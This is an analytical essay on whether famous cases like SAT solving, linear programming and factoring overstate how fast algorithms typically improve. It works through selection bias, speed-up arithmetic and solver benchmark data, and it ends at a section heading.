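# How typical are the standard examples of fast algorithmic progress?

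## What does it mean to say that algorithms improve slowly?

Computers solve many problems far faster than they did a few decades ago, partly because hardware got faster and partly because researchers found better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs carry out. People disagree about how much of the gain came from algorithms. Some conclude from SAT solving, linear programming and integer factoring that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware. Sceptics answer that these problems became famous because progress on them was unusually fast, and that algorithms in general improve slowly.

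SAT (Boolean satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Linear programming is the problem of finding the highest or lowest value of a linear quantity, such as a refinery's total costs, under linear constraints. Integer factoring is the problem of finding the prime numbers whose product is a given whole number.

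Some claims about algorithmic progress are very strong. UW CSE's *Software progress beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska as saying that better algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial". Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Lazowska co-chaired a working group of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council wrote in 2010 that "in many areas" the gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the council based this on a single example, progress in linear solvers.

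### Three sceptical claims and the claim they oppose

"Algorithms improve slowly" bundles together at least three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The first is the selection claim, that people picked the standard examples because those examples had improved fast. Even *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which optimists often cite, warns that the most noticeable algorithmic problems may be the ones with unusually fast (or unusually slow) progress. If the selection claim is right, the famous cases are weak evidence about the typical problem, which might still have improved quickly without anybody writing it up.

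The stagnation claim is that most algorithm families improve little. An algorithm family is all the algorithms that solve one stated problem. For instance, merge sort and bubble sort are two of the 18 algorithms that Sherry and Thompson list for comparison sorting, the problem of ordering items by comparing them with each other. Their survey of 113 families is the main evidence for the claim. They found little or no improvement in around half of the families, which is not quite "most".

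Another claim, the bloat claim, is that ordinary software wastes any gains from better algorithms and faster machines. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth repeated a half-joking law, which he credited to Reiser, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. This is a separate matter from how quickly algorithms improve. The bloat claim could be true even if researchers improved every algorithm family every year, since an office program may be slow for reasons unrelated to its sorting routine, and it could be false even if algorithms had not improved since 1980.

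The opposing view is that algorithmic progress is typically about as large as hardware progress. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* on Overcoming Bias, put the growth rates of algorithms "well within a factor of two of hardware rates". Grace estimated that, for tasks in the areas she examined, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

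If a third of all algorithm families had improved faster than hardware and the rest had not improved at all, the council's claim about progress "in many areas" would be true. Hanson's parity claim would be false, if "typically" refers to the middle of the distribution. A sceptic can therefore refute Hanson's claim without refuting the council's, so it matters which claim an argument addresses.

### Problem size and the worst case

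An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one formula to satisfy or one number to factor. A solver is a program that people run on instances of a class of problems. It often implements many algorithms that work together.

How much a better algorithm helps usually depends on the size of the input. Suppose a program has to look for a name in an alphabetical list of one million names. Linear search checks each name in turn from the top, so if the name is last or missing, it makes 1,000,000 comparisons. Binary search checks the middle name first. Because the list is in order, that comparison rules out half of it, the next rules out half of what remains, and so on. Twenty comparisons always suffice, because twenty halvings exhaust any list shorter than 2^20, or 1,048,576.

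The speed-up factor is the old running time (or step count) divided by the new one for the same task. For a million names, it is 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000. For a thousand names, binary search needs 10 comparisons and the factor is 100. For a billion names, it needs 30 and the factor is over 33 million. How much better binary search is therefore depends on the problem size, and no single factor applies to all sizes.

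Computer scientists describe an algorithm by how its work grows with the problem size, n. An algorithm is O(n²), read "order n squared", if the number of steps never exceeds some constant times n² once n is large enough. Linear search, where doubling the list doubles the work, is O(n). Binary search, where doubling the list adds one comparison, is O(log n). The notation drops constant factors and smaller terms. In an example from Sherry and Thompson, sorting n file names might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, or 500,500 for 1,000 names, and the notation keeps only the n².

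Dropping constants matters little when n is large. Suppose each step of binary search took ten times as long as a step of linear search. On a list of a million names, binary search would still be 5,000 times faster, down from 50,000. On a list of 16 names, though, linear search would be faster.

These counts are also for the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. Linear search finds the first name on the list in one comparison, and takes about half a million on average if every position is equally likely. Sherry and Thompson use the worst case because it requires no assumption about which inputs are likely, and because papers on algorithms report it more often than any other measure.

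An algorithm's worst case can be a poor guide to how it performs on the instances people actually have. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments of true and false, so trying them all takes exponential time. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares this to guessing the combination of a lock, where each extra dial multiplies the number of combinations by ten. Trying every combination is conceivable with four dials but hopeless with fifty. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest formulas, but solvers can still solve many large formulas from industry because those aren't the hardest ones.

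A theorist who tracks worst-case complexity and an engineer who times solvers can reach different conclusions about the same two decades, both accurate. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found a similar pattern in linear programming, where theory moved little over the period while solvers became about nine times faster on the same machine. The distinction matters because the survey behind the stagnation claim tracks growth rates, whereas much of the optimists' evidence on SAT and linear programming consists of running times.

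### Dividing the credit between machine and program

When a new program on a new machine beats an old program on an old machine, how much of the credit belongs to each? The standard method is to run old and new programs on one machine, which gives algorithmic progress, then to run one program on the old and new machines, which gives hardware progress, and to multiply the two factors. If T stands for running time, the arithmetic is:

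T(old program, old machine) / T(new program, new machine) = [T(old program, old machine) / T(old program, new machine)] × [T(old program, new machine) / T(new program, new machine)]

The first bracket is hardware progress and the second is algorithmic progress. The old program's running time on the new machine appears in both and cancels, so for any single instance the product of the two is exactly the total speedup.

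Koch and colleagues did roughly this for linear programming and for mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. To measure the hardware speedup, they ran version 7 of the commercial solver CPLEX, from 2000, on a Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. The modern machine was 21 times faster on average over 33 linear programs, with a range from 16 to nearly 47, and 20 times faster on average in a second test on network-flow problems. To measure the algorithmic speedup, they compared the best result from any of their solvers from around 2001 with the best from any of those from around 2020, all on the modern machine. The newer solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying the hardware and algorithmic speedups gives a combined speedup of about 20 × 9 = 180 for linear programs and 20 × 50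 = 1,000 for mixed-integer programs.

The average speedups of 9 and 50 are geometric means, which suit factors better than ordinary averages. If one instance speeds up by a factor of 1 and another by 100, the ordinary average is 50.5, mostly because of the second instance. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, which is 10.

The factor of 1,000 is the product of two averages over different sets of instances, not a direct timing. Koch and colleagues also warn that progress from algorithms and progress from hardware "cannot be easily separated". The newer solvers could use eight processor cores, while the older ones mostly used one, so some of what counts as algorithmic progress depends on multi-core hardware.

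The split between hardware and algorithms can also depend on the order of the steps. The middle step of the calculation could be the new program on the old machine instead of the old program on the new one. The total would be the same, but hardware might get a different share of it. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried all four combinations, with machines from 1999 and 2019, and counted how many of 200 instances each solver finished within 15 minutes apiece. Grasp, a solver from 1996, finished 73 on the old machine and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, from 2019, went from 77 to 195. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore made little difference to Grasp but more than doubled the number of instances MapleSat19 solved. These are counts, so they should not be multiplied like speed-up factors. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19 did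 so badly on the old machine partly because it was tuned for modern hardware.

### Factors, yearly rates and percentages

Speed-up factors over different periods are hard to compare, so researchers convert them to a yearly rate, the constant annual gain that would compound to the same factor. For a speed-up factor F over t years, the rate is

r = F^(1/t) - 1

An improvement by a factor of 1,000 over 20 years averages 1,000^(1/20) - 1, or about 41 percent a year. The factor of 50 that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer programming gives 22 percent. These averages don't show whether progress was steady. A single discovery worth a factor of 1,000 in the third year, followed by seventeen years without improvement, also averages 41 percent.

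Because progress compounds, the meaning of "about as large as hardware progress" also depends on how the two are compared. Hanson wrote about growth rates, which are most naturally compared by counting doublings. In the study by Koch and colleagues, hardware improved by a factor of 20 (about 4.3 doublings), algorithms for linear programming by a factor of 9 (about 3.2), and those for mixed-integer programming by a factor of 50 (about 5.6). Algorithmic progress was thus roughly three quarters as large as hardware progress for linear programming and 1.3 times as large for mixed-integer programming, both within Hanson's factor of two. Dividing the raw factors instead gives ratios of 0.45 and 2.5, which are both outside that range.

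Percentages can also mislead, because a cut in running time is a different number from the matching gain in speed. A program that takes 50 percent less time is 100 percent faster, and one that takes 90 percent less time is ten times as fast. In general, if running time falls by a fraction c, speed rises by c / (1 - c). Grace found that in SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, industrial and handcrafted problems took on average 35 percent less time after two years, or 19 percent less per year. Speed therefore rose by a factor of 1 / 0.65, about 1.54, over two years, or about 24 percent a year. Comparing Grace's 19 percent with a 41 percent yearly gain in hardware speed would understate SAT progress, because that hardware gain is equivalent to a 29 percent cut in time.

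### What counts as software progress

People use "software progress" to mean at least three things. It can mean that the best known algorithm for a problem improves, as when binary search replaces linear search. It can mean that programmers keep the same algorithm but write code that suits the machine better. And it can mean that the programs people use every day run faster.

Specialists have made similar distinctions for a while. Fichte and colleagues cite a 2005 overview in which Mitchell attributed the success of SAT solving to improved algorithms and implementation techniques and more powerful machines. In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues look for future speed in software, algorithms and hardware architecture. They treat removing bloat and tailoring code to hardware as work on software, separate from the search for new algorithms.

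Comparisons between old and new solvers mix the first two meanings. Koch and colleagues attribute the gains in linear programming to better preprocessing, parallel versions of existing methods, and linear algebra that takes more advantage of zeros in the data. Much of that is implementation. They couldn't divide the credit further, partly because they don't know exactly which features each vendor added. Sherry and Thompson count only reductions in worst-case complexity, so they don't count a parallel version that spreads the same work over more processors, or a version that needs less memory. An optimist citing solver timings and a sceptic citing the survey may therefore mean different things by "algorithmic progress".

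The speed users experience is even less closely tied to algorithmic progress, because a program can contain an excellent algorithm and still be slow for other reasons. Wirth himself complained that text editors once fitted into 8,000 bytes of storage and by 1995 needed a hundred times as much for what he considered the same basic job. He blamed both the time pressure designers faced and vendors' willingness to adopt almost any feature users wanted.

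## How did SAT, linear programming and factoring become the standard examples?

By the late 1990s people were already citing factoring as a problem where algorithms had contributed more than hardware. *Re: Moore's law*, a mailing-list post from June 1998, attributed almost all of the previous 25 years' progress in factoring large integers to better algorithms. By contrast, it attributed almost all of the progress in sorting an unordered list to hardware.

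The linear programming example came from people who worked on solvers. Bixby, who worked at both the solver company ILOG and Rice University, reviewed progress in the field in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs: A Decade and More of Progress* (2002). *Operations Research* invited him to write the article for its 50th anniversary issue, which is a natural occasion for a success story. SAT joined the list later. Sherry and Thompson credit Grace's 2013 report for both SAT and factoring in their list of earlier measurements of progress.

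SAT, linear programming and factoring are now showcase domains, problem areas that people repeatedly cite as evidence that algorithms improve fast. This is in large part because of two reports, one sent to the US President in 2010 and the other by Grace.

### The council's sidebar

In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed federal spending on computing research. The council wanted more of this research and estimated that its main proposals would need at least $1 billion a year. Its claim about algorithms appears in a one-page sidebar titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law".

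The council wrote that algorithmic gains had "vastly exceeded" processor gains "in many areas", and named four fields whose algorithms had evolved remarkably in the previous decade: speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning. It gave no figures for these fields because the improvement was as much in quality as in running time. For numerical algorithms, it offered "just one example" from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. He reported that better algorithms had sped up the solution of a production-planning problem by a factor of 43,000 in fifteen years. The council then gave a second figure from Grötschel, for mixed-integer programming.

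Sherry and Thompson's complaint that the council relied on a single example is therefore almost right. The council made a claim about many fields but supported it with two numbers, both from the same expert and both from mathematical optimisation, the one field where figures were easy to get. The other fields may have improved just as much, but the council had no measurements to show that.

The claim spread after the *New York Times* covered it in March 2011. Ray Kurzweil's website soon summarised the story, with the production-planning speed-up as the evidence. In a passage reposted on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, Lazowska admitted that progress is harder to measure on nonnumerical tasks. He pointed to recent advances in language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision, but again gave no figure.

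In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their survey, Sherry and Thompson quoted the council's sentence without the words "in many areas". Without those words, the sentence is a claim about algorithms in general, which is much easier to attack. The published paper includes them.

### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI explained in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that it wanted data bearing on an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms they run on. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably double in quality every few years, such an explosion might also take years. She called the report a collection of "first glances" at areas where improvement is easy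 to measure.

| Domain | What Grace found | Main sources of data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Solvers got faster, by very different amounts on different problems | Regular competitions, plus instances that an expert picked afterwards |
| Chess and Go | Steady gains over decades, about half of them from hardware | Rating lists, tournaments and some expert estimates |
| Factoring | Larger and larger records, with an unclear contribution from hardware | Lists of records |
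| Physics simulations | About half of the gains came from hardware | A report arguing for more simulation research |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | Tests and talks by solver developers and other experts |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with some recent exceptions in vision | Recurring evaluations and published results |

Her headline, that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains, summarises very uneven evidence. The chess estimate is a good example. The best chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them. Estimating how much of that gain came from hardware requires knowing how many points a faster machine adds.

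Grace cites a rule of thumb, which she calls "forum folklore", that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained a year and software for the other 20, so algorithmic progress is two thirds as large as hardware progress, which is within her range. She also cites an older estimate that a program must run six times as fast to search one level deeper in the tree of possible moves, and that the extra level adds about 200 points. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 77 points. Hardware would then account for nearly 39 of the 50 points and software for only 11, less than a third as much. The older estimate probably overstates hardware's contribution in recent decades, because stronger programs gain less from each extra level. But both inputs look reasonable and they give quite different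 answers, and Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy.

She did find good evidence that software mattered. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of the chess program Rybka scored about 200 points above version 1.1, the best program of 2006.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a handicap of one extra piece, which the weaker player places on the board before the game. In tests on three Go programs, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace judged this consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress. But she often didn't know what machines the programs had used, and teams tended to bring better machines to important tournaments.

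For physics, Grace relied on the Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*. One of its charts shows that hardware and other improvements contributed about equally to progress in magnetic fusion simulations. The same volume has a more dramatic case, the simulation of model spin systems (simplified models of magnetic materials). Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers made these simulations about a thousand times faster, and better algorithms made them another ten million times faster.

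Sherry and Thompson don't count chess ratings as measurements of an algorithm. They argue that such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem statement or answers that anyone can verify as optimal. Chess has exact rules, but in most positions nobody can verify that a given move is the best. SAT, linear programming and factoring all have exact statements and answers that a computer can check. That probably helps explain why they have lasted as examples while chess, which both the council and Grace used, mostly has not.

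The headline lost some of its context, as the council's claim had. Grace's version covered only "tasks in these areas". *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, opens without that limit, with the claim that algorithms contribute 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware to overall performance progress. AI Impacts did add "with low confidence", and noted that it had not updated Grace's findings since 2013 and that machine learning in particular had sped up since then.

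### Examples that people chose afterwards

Grace was open about how her examples were chosen. She wrote that the physics simulations were "selected after the fact to exhibit performance increases due to software", and that mixed-integer programming came to people's attention because its performance had improved. She thought that Grötschel had "very likely" chosen his production-planning problem to show a large speed-up, and that João Marques-Silva's SAT instances were used to illustrate fast progress.

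The background of the physics report supports her suspicion. According to Keyes's *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, the Department of Energy gathered more than 300 computational scientists in June 2003 and asked them what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times the computer power. Jardin's *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* describes the participants as scientists the department already funded. In his cover letter to the finished report, Keyes urged the department to support more research groups and provide them with machines. This doesn't make the fusion chart wrong, but scientists making the case for their field have little reason to include a simulation method that hadn't improved since 1980.

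The council's evidence and Grace's also overlap. Grace thanks about two dozen people for pointing her to information or helping her interpret it. They include Lazowska, who co-chaired the council's working group, and Grötschel, who had supplied its numbers, as well as Keyes and Marques-Silva. Asking experts is a normal way to find data, but Grace's report and the council's sidebar are therefore not independent samples of computer science.

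In a forum thread about the report, one reader guessed that Grace had mostly picked the problems with the most easily available data. Picking problems this way can cause selection bias, the error of judging a whole group from members chosen for a reason tied to the result, because people tend to run contests and keep records where they expect something to change. If records were as easy to find for stagnant problems as for fast-moving ones, convenience would make the sample small and odd but wouldn't favor either kind.

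### Four filters

In her section on selection, Grace advises readers of such figures to consider the authors' motives, to trust competitions over retrospective comparisons (measurements on problems that somebody chose after learning how much performance on them had improved), and to prefer problems that people singled out early. She also recommends treating the estimates as optimistic in many cases.

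Her advice covers several kinds of selection, which do not all bias the examples in the same direction. An example passes through at least four filters before a reader sees it.

People's choice of which problems to write about pushes estimates up. Researchers and journalists have a story when a problem becomes a thousand times easier, but usually have none when it stays as hard as it was. Grace acknowledges that unusually slow progress can also attract attention, and the 1998 post did mention sorting. But problems with slow progress tend to appear as contrasts to those with fast progress, and rarely get their own articles.

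On balance, the choice of which problems get benchmarks probably also makes algorithmic progress look faster than is typical. Grace calls this effect "more ambiguous", though she thinks it could be large. A benchmark gives developers a target, so the quantity it measures may improve faster than the quality that users want. Her example is voice recognition, where accuracy in specific circumstances is easier to measure than the range of circumstances in which a system works well. However, developers also care about things like generality and ease of maintenance, and may give up speed for them, which would slow measured progress. A problem for which somebody found an unbeatable algorithm long ago hardly needs a benchmark, so its lack of further progress goes unrecorded.

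The choice of which instances stay in a benchmark also affects the estimate of progress, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Grace worried that contest organisers might keep the instances that they expect to remain at a suitable difficulty. If they drop instances that are about to become trivial, they lose some of the fastest improvers, and the estimate falls. If they drop instances that look hopeless, they lose cases with no progress, and the estimate rises. Timeouts can also shift the estimate either way. An instance that no solver finishes in either year has no running times to compare, so it is left out of the average, which raises the estimate. An instance that goes from unsolved to solved is left out too, which lowers the estimate, and it may be the biggest improvement of all. Grace's own charts include a clear case of upward pressure. From a set of employee-scheduling benchmarks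 from the University of Nottingham, she left out any that an algorithm had already solved perfectly when the records began. That makes sense for a chart of progress, but it raises the estimate because those benchmarks had no room to improve.

The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on which years people compare. On one chess rating list, the top program of 2013 stood 256 points above the top program of 2006 with the same number of processors, and almost all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008. If we treat the whole gain as one jump, progress averaged about 37 points a year from 2006 to 2013, about 85 from 2006 to the end of 2008, and roughly zero from 2009 on. Someone who picks the years after seeing the curve can therefore push the estimate up or down. People are more likely to write about a field just after a burst of progress, so estimates are probably too high more often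 than too low.

### How large the bias could be

An invented example shows how far the first filter alone can move an estimate. Suppose that computer science has 100 fields. In 60 of them the best algorithm never improves, in 30 it improves by 20 percent a year, and in 10 it improves by 100 percent a year. The mean rate is

(60 × 0 + 30 × 20 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 16 percent a year

and the median is 0, because more than half of the fields stand still.

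Now suppose that the number of articles about a field is proportional to its rate of improvement. The stagnant fields get no articles. If a field that improves by 20 percent gets 20 articles, one that improves by 100 percent gets 100. The 30 moderate fields then get 600 articles between them and the 10 fast ones get 1,000. Somebody who reads all 1,600 and averages the rates finds

(600 × 20 + 1,000 × 100) / 1,600 = 70 percent a year

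That is more than four times the true mean, even though no article contains an error. The size of the gap depends on how much the fields differ. If all 100 had improved by 16 percent a year, the average article would also report 16 percent. Real algorithm families differ a lot. In their earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson found differences of orders of magnitude among just five.

Strict proportionality is too strong an assumption, since people sometimes write about problems whose algorithms haven't improved. If half of the articles were about fields picked at random and the other half followed the proportional rule, the average would be 43 percent, still far above 16 percent.

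A reader who knew the rule could try to correct for it by giving less weight to the fields with more coverage. This would recover the three-to-one ratio of moderate to fast fields, but not the number of stagnant fields, because those have no success stories to count. If there were 600 stagnant fields instead of 60, the true mean would fall to 2.5 percent a year, but the average across articles would still be 70 percent. Collecting more success stories under the same rule would not help. To count the stagnant fields, somebody has to list the fields first and then look up their progress.

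### What a biased sample is still good for

Grace replies that for many purposes it doesn't matter much whether the sample is representative. She argues that trends that hold robustly over a range of cases probably continue outside that range, and that a sample skewed toward fast progress still shows the high end, if readers treat it as such.

The point about the high end seems right to me as far as the choice of field goes, and it is worth something.

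Fast examples refute the claim that algorithms never keep pace with hardware, and enough of them would establish the council's claim about "many areas". But a figure overstates how fast its field moved as a whole if someone picked the instance or the years, and not just the field, for their large speed-up.

The argument from robust trends is weaker because it assumes that fields without articles are like those with them, which is what the sceptics dispute. In the invented example, every field with an article improves by at least 20 percent a year, and all 60 fields without one improve by less than that.

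Grace wanted to know how fast algorithms might improve once advanced AI depends on them, and she expected that work to attract far more investment than past problems had. The high end may be more useful for that question, because problems that already get a lot of effort are arguably a better guide than the median textbook problem. But the missing slow cases matter a great deal when people cite her figures as evidence of how fast algorithms typically improve.

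## How fast have SAT solvers improved?

SAT is a good test of the selection claim because people have measured solvers' progress on instances chosen in very different ways. João Marques-Silva chose instances that show how quickly solvers improved. The SAT competitions, held most years since 2002, use hundreds of instances from many contributors. The two sources give very different rates of progress, as they should if selection matters as much within a field as sceptics think it does between fields, but selection is only part of the reason.

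### Backtracking search

Solvers take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and the formula is true if every clause is true. Here is one with four variables and five clauses:

1. a or b
2. not-a or not-c or d
3. not-a or not-c or not-d
4. not-a or c or d
5. not-a or c or not-d

A program could simply try all 16 assignments here, but with 300 variables there would be about 10^90.

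In the early 1990s most solvers that could also prove a formula unsatisfiable used a method from the 1960s called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. DPLL guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Something follows whenever every part of a clause but one is false, because the last part then has to be true. On the formula above, DPLL might go like this:

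- It guesses that a is true. Clause 1 is now true. Clauses 2 to 5 each have two parts left, so nothing follows.
- It guesses that b is true. Again nothing follows.
- It guesses that c is true. Clause 2 now requires d to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, which is a dead end.
- It switches c to false. Clause 4 requires d to be true and clause 5 requires it to be false, a second dead end.
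- Both values of c have failed, so it goes back to b and makes it false. This doesn't help, but DPLL tries both values of c again and hits two more dead ends.
- Both values of b have failed, so it makes a false. Clauses 2 to 5 are now true, and clause 1 requires b to be true. The formula is satisfied, whatever c and d are.

A careful program would not have guessed a value for b, since clause 1 was already true by then. In a formula with thousands of variables, irrelevant guesses are much harder to spot, and each one made between a and c doubles the wasted work. With 20 of them, DPLL would reach the same two contradictions 2^20 times each, for a total of about two million dead ends.

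### Learning from dead ends

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) keeps the guessing and the deduction, but also works out why each dead end happened. At the first one, clauses 2 and 3 disagreed about d. Whichever value d has, one of them can be true only if a or c is false. The solver therefore adds a new clause:

6. not-a or not-c

Clause 6 follows from the original formula, so it doesn't rule out any solutions. It doesn't contain b, so the solver can jump back past b to the point where only a had a value. There, clause 6 requires c to be false. Clauses 4 and 5 now contradict each other, and together they imply "not-a or c". Combined with clause 6, that leaves just "not-a". The solver makes a false for good, clause 1 makes b true, and the search is over after two dead ends instead of four. With 20 irrelevant guesses in between, the solver would still reach only two dead ends, instead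 of two million.

Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built clause learning into Grasp in 1996. Chaff, from 2001, added a faster way to detect when a clause forces a variable's value. It tracked only two parts of each clause, because a clause can't force a value while two of its parts are not yet false. When guessing, it gave priority to variables that had appeared in recent conflicts. Later solvers simplify the formula before and during the search, restart often, and delete learned clauses that don't seem useful.

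Fichte and colleagues provide some evidence of how much of the gain came from better algorithms rather than careful programming. They ran solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. On a machine from 2019, Knuth's DPLL solver finished 4 of 200 instances and his CDCL solver finished 98. When a preprocessor simplified the formulas first, the counts were 45 and 104. The algorithm therefore made a large difference with the programming style held fixed, though preprocessing closed much of the gap. Most of this progress does not appear in a survey of worst-case complexity.

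### Hand-picked instances and competition instances

Marques-Silva's records, which Grace reprints, cover the years in which CDCL arrived. They include these times, in seconds:

| Instance | Time in 1994 | Time in 1996 | Time in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 40.66 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| bf1355-638 | 1,805.21 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.01 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
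| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

The second instance got about 180,000 times faster in seven years, an average factor of 5.6 per year. Most of the gain came in the first two years, when the time fell by a factor of about 16,000. Nobody seems to know what hardware produced these times, so faster machines may account for some of the gain, but they can't account for much of a factor that size. An expert chose these instances to illustrate progress, yet their speedups range from none visible, for c6288, to more than a hundred-thousandfold.

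The competition data look very different. In results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, Grace found 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted instance appeared in two consecutive competitions and some solver finished it. For each case, she divided the best time in the later year by the best time in the earlier year. The mean ratio was 0.65, which gives the 19 percent yearly cut in running time mentioned earlier. The ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, except that a few instances took two to ten times longer than before.

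The speed-up also differed a lot between her two intervals. From 2007 to 2009 the mean ratio was 0.75, or 13 percent less time a year. From 2009 to 2011 it was 0.41, or 36 percent less. The organisers used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009, but in 2011 they switched to newer processors with a larger cache and 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 2. Grace thinks the speed-up was too large for the new machines to explain, which is plausible, but only the 2007 to 2009 figure is unaffected by the hardware change.

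Grace used a different method for the random instances, because the organisers generate new ones for every competition. For each type of random formula, she compared the instance at the 25th percentile of solving time across years, and did the same at the 75th. Solving times fell by 12 percent a year at the 25th percentile and 29 percent at the 75th. Grace argued that tuning to familiar instances hadn't inflated her results much, since solvers had improved more on the random ones, which developers can't tune for in advance. By her figures, solvers improved more on random instances at the 75th percentile but not at the 25th, where 12 percent is less than the 19 percent for repeated instances.

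Solvers improved more on harder instances. Repeated instances that had first taken less than a second needed 9 percent less time each year, those between 1 and 100 seconds needed 14 percent less, and those above 100 seconds needed 24 percent less. Part of this pattern may be noise. Suppose solvers don't improve at all, and an instance is equally likely to take 10 or 20 seconds on each run. For instances that first took 10 seconds, the ratio of later to earlier time is 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so solvers seem to get worse. For those that first took 20 seconds, the ratio is 0.5 or 1, which averages 0.75, so solvers seem to get better.

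The mean of all four ratios is 1.125, so solvers that haven't changed appear to have slowed down. This is why Grace warns that her weighting understates progress. It counts an instance heavily if some solver happened to finish it quickly in the first year.

Her summary gives a range of 5 to 15 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with her tables. The 19 percent for repeated instances and the 29 percent for the harder random ones are both above that range, and the tables show 31 to 45 percent for 2009 to 2011 alone. The tables are the better guide because they list the instances and years each figure covers.

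Solvers became about 1.5 times faster on typical competition instances over two years, and about 16,000 times faster on one of Marques-Silva's instances. But Marques-Silva's records cover 1994 to 2001 and Grace's competition data cover 2007 to 2011, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of instances from the effect of the choice of years.

A later test by Marques-Silva compared five solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine instances, two of which no solver could finish in 1,800 seconds. Between MiniSat, from 2003, and PicoSAT, from 2008, times fell on three of the other seven instances and rose on four, although some of those times were already tiny. Instances chosen by the same expert thus show spectacular progress in the 1990s and very little a few years later. The period measured evidently matters a lot, but the test can't show how much Marques-Silva's choice of instances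 added to the progress measured in the 1990s, because it has no random sample from those years.

### Twenty years of software against twenty years of hardware

The Time Leap Challenge by Fichte and colleagues covers a longer period. Its main contest pitted old solvers on a 2019 machine against new solvers on a 1999 one. Of the 200 instances, each solver finished this many:

| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
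|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| Siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers finished 71 to 93 instances on the new machine, and the new solvers finished 77 to 106 on the old one. The new solver finished more instances in eight of the nine possible pairings of a new solver with an old one. Fichte and colleagues report seven, but their own counts give eight. They also counted the instances finished by any of a team's three solvers, and the teams tied at 124.

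On average, the old solvers finished about 53 instances on the old machine and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers finished 94 and 191. If the hardware changes first, it adds 27 instances and the software then adds 111. If the software changes first, it adds 41 and the hardware then adds 97. Hardware therefore accounts for 20 to 70 percent of the improvement, depending on the order. Software adds a bit more than hardware when each is changed first (41 instances against 27) and when each is changed second (111 against 97).

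These results depend on the set of instances. Fichte and colleagues wanted instances that old solvers had some chance of finishing but that wouldn't be trivial for new ones. They rejected a collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved nearly every instance in under a second. They also passed over the full sets from recent competitions, since many of those instances were too large for the old machine. That probably hurt the new solvers' results, since they can handle formulas that would overwhelm Grasp. The set they chose draws on competitions from 2009 and 2012, and researchers have often used it for tuning. This favors the new solvers, whose developers could have tuned them on it. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

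The number of solved instances is also a poor measure of how much faster a solver is. Grace found that running times in the competitions span about six orders of magnitude. If 200 instances were spread evenly over that range, a solver that was twice as fast would finish only about 10 more before the time limit. The best old solver finished 93 on the new machine and the best new solver finished 106 on the old machine, so the gap between them could reflect more than a factor of two in speed. Counts are even less informative when a solver finishes nearly every instance. MapleSat19 finished 195 of 200 on the new machine, so a solver ten times as fast could have finished at most five more.

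Fichte and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for other instances or for old solvers they missed, and they did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. They conclude that algorithms have been "at least as important" as hardware for SAT, and their data support this for this set of instances and these two machines.

### Past winners on one machine

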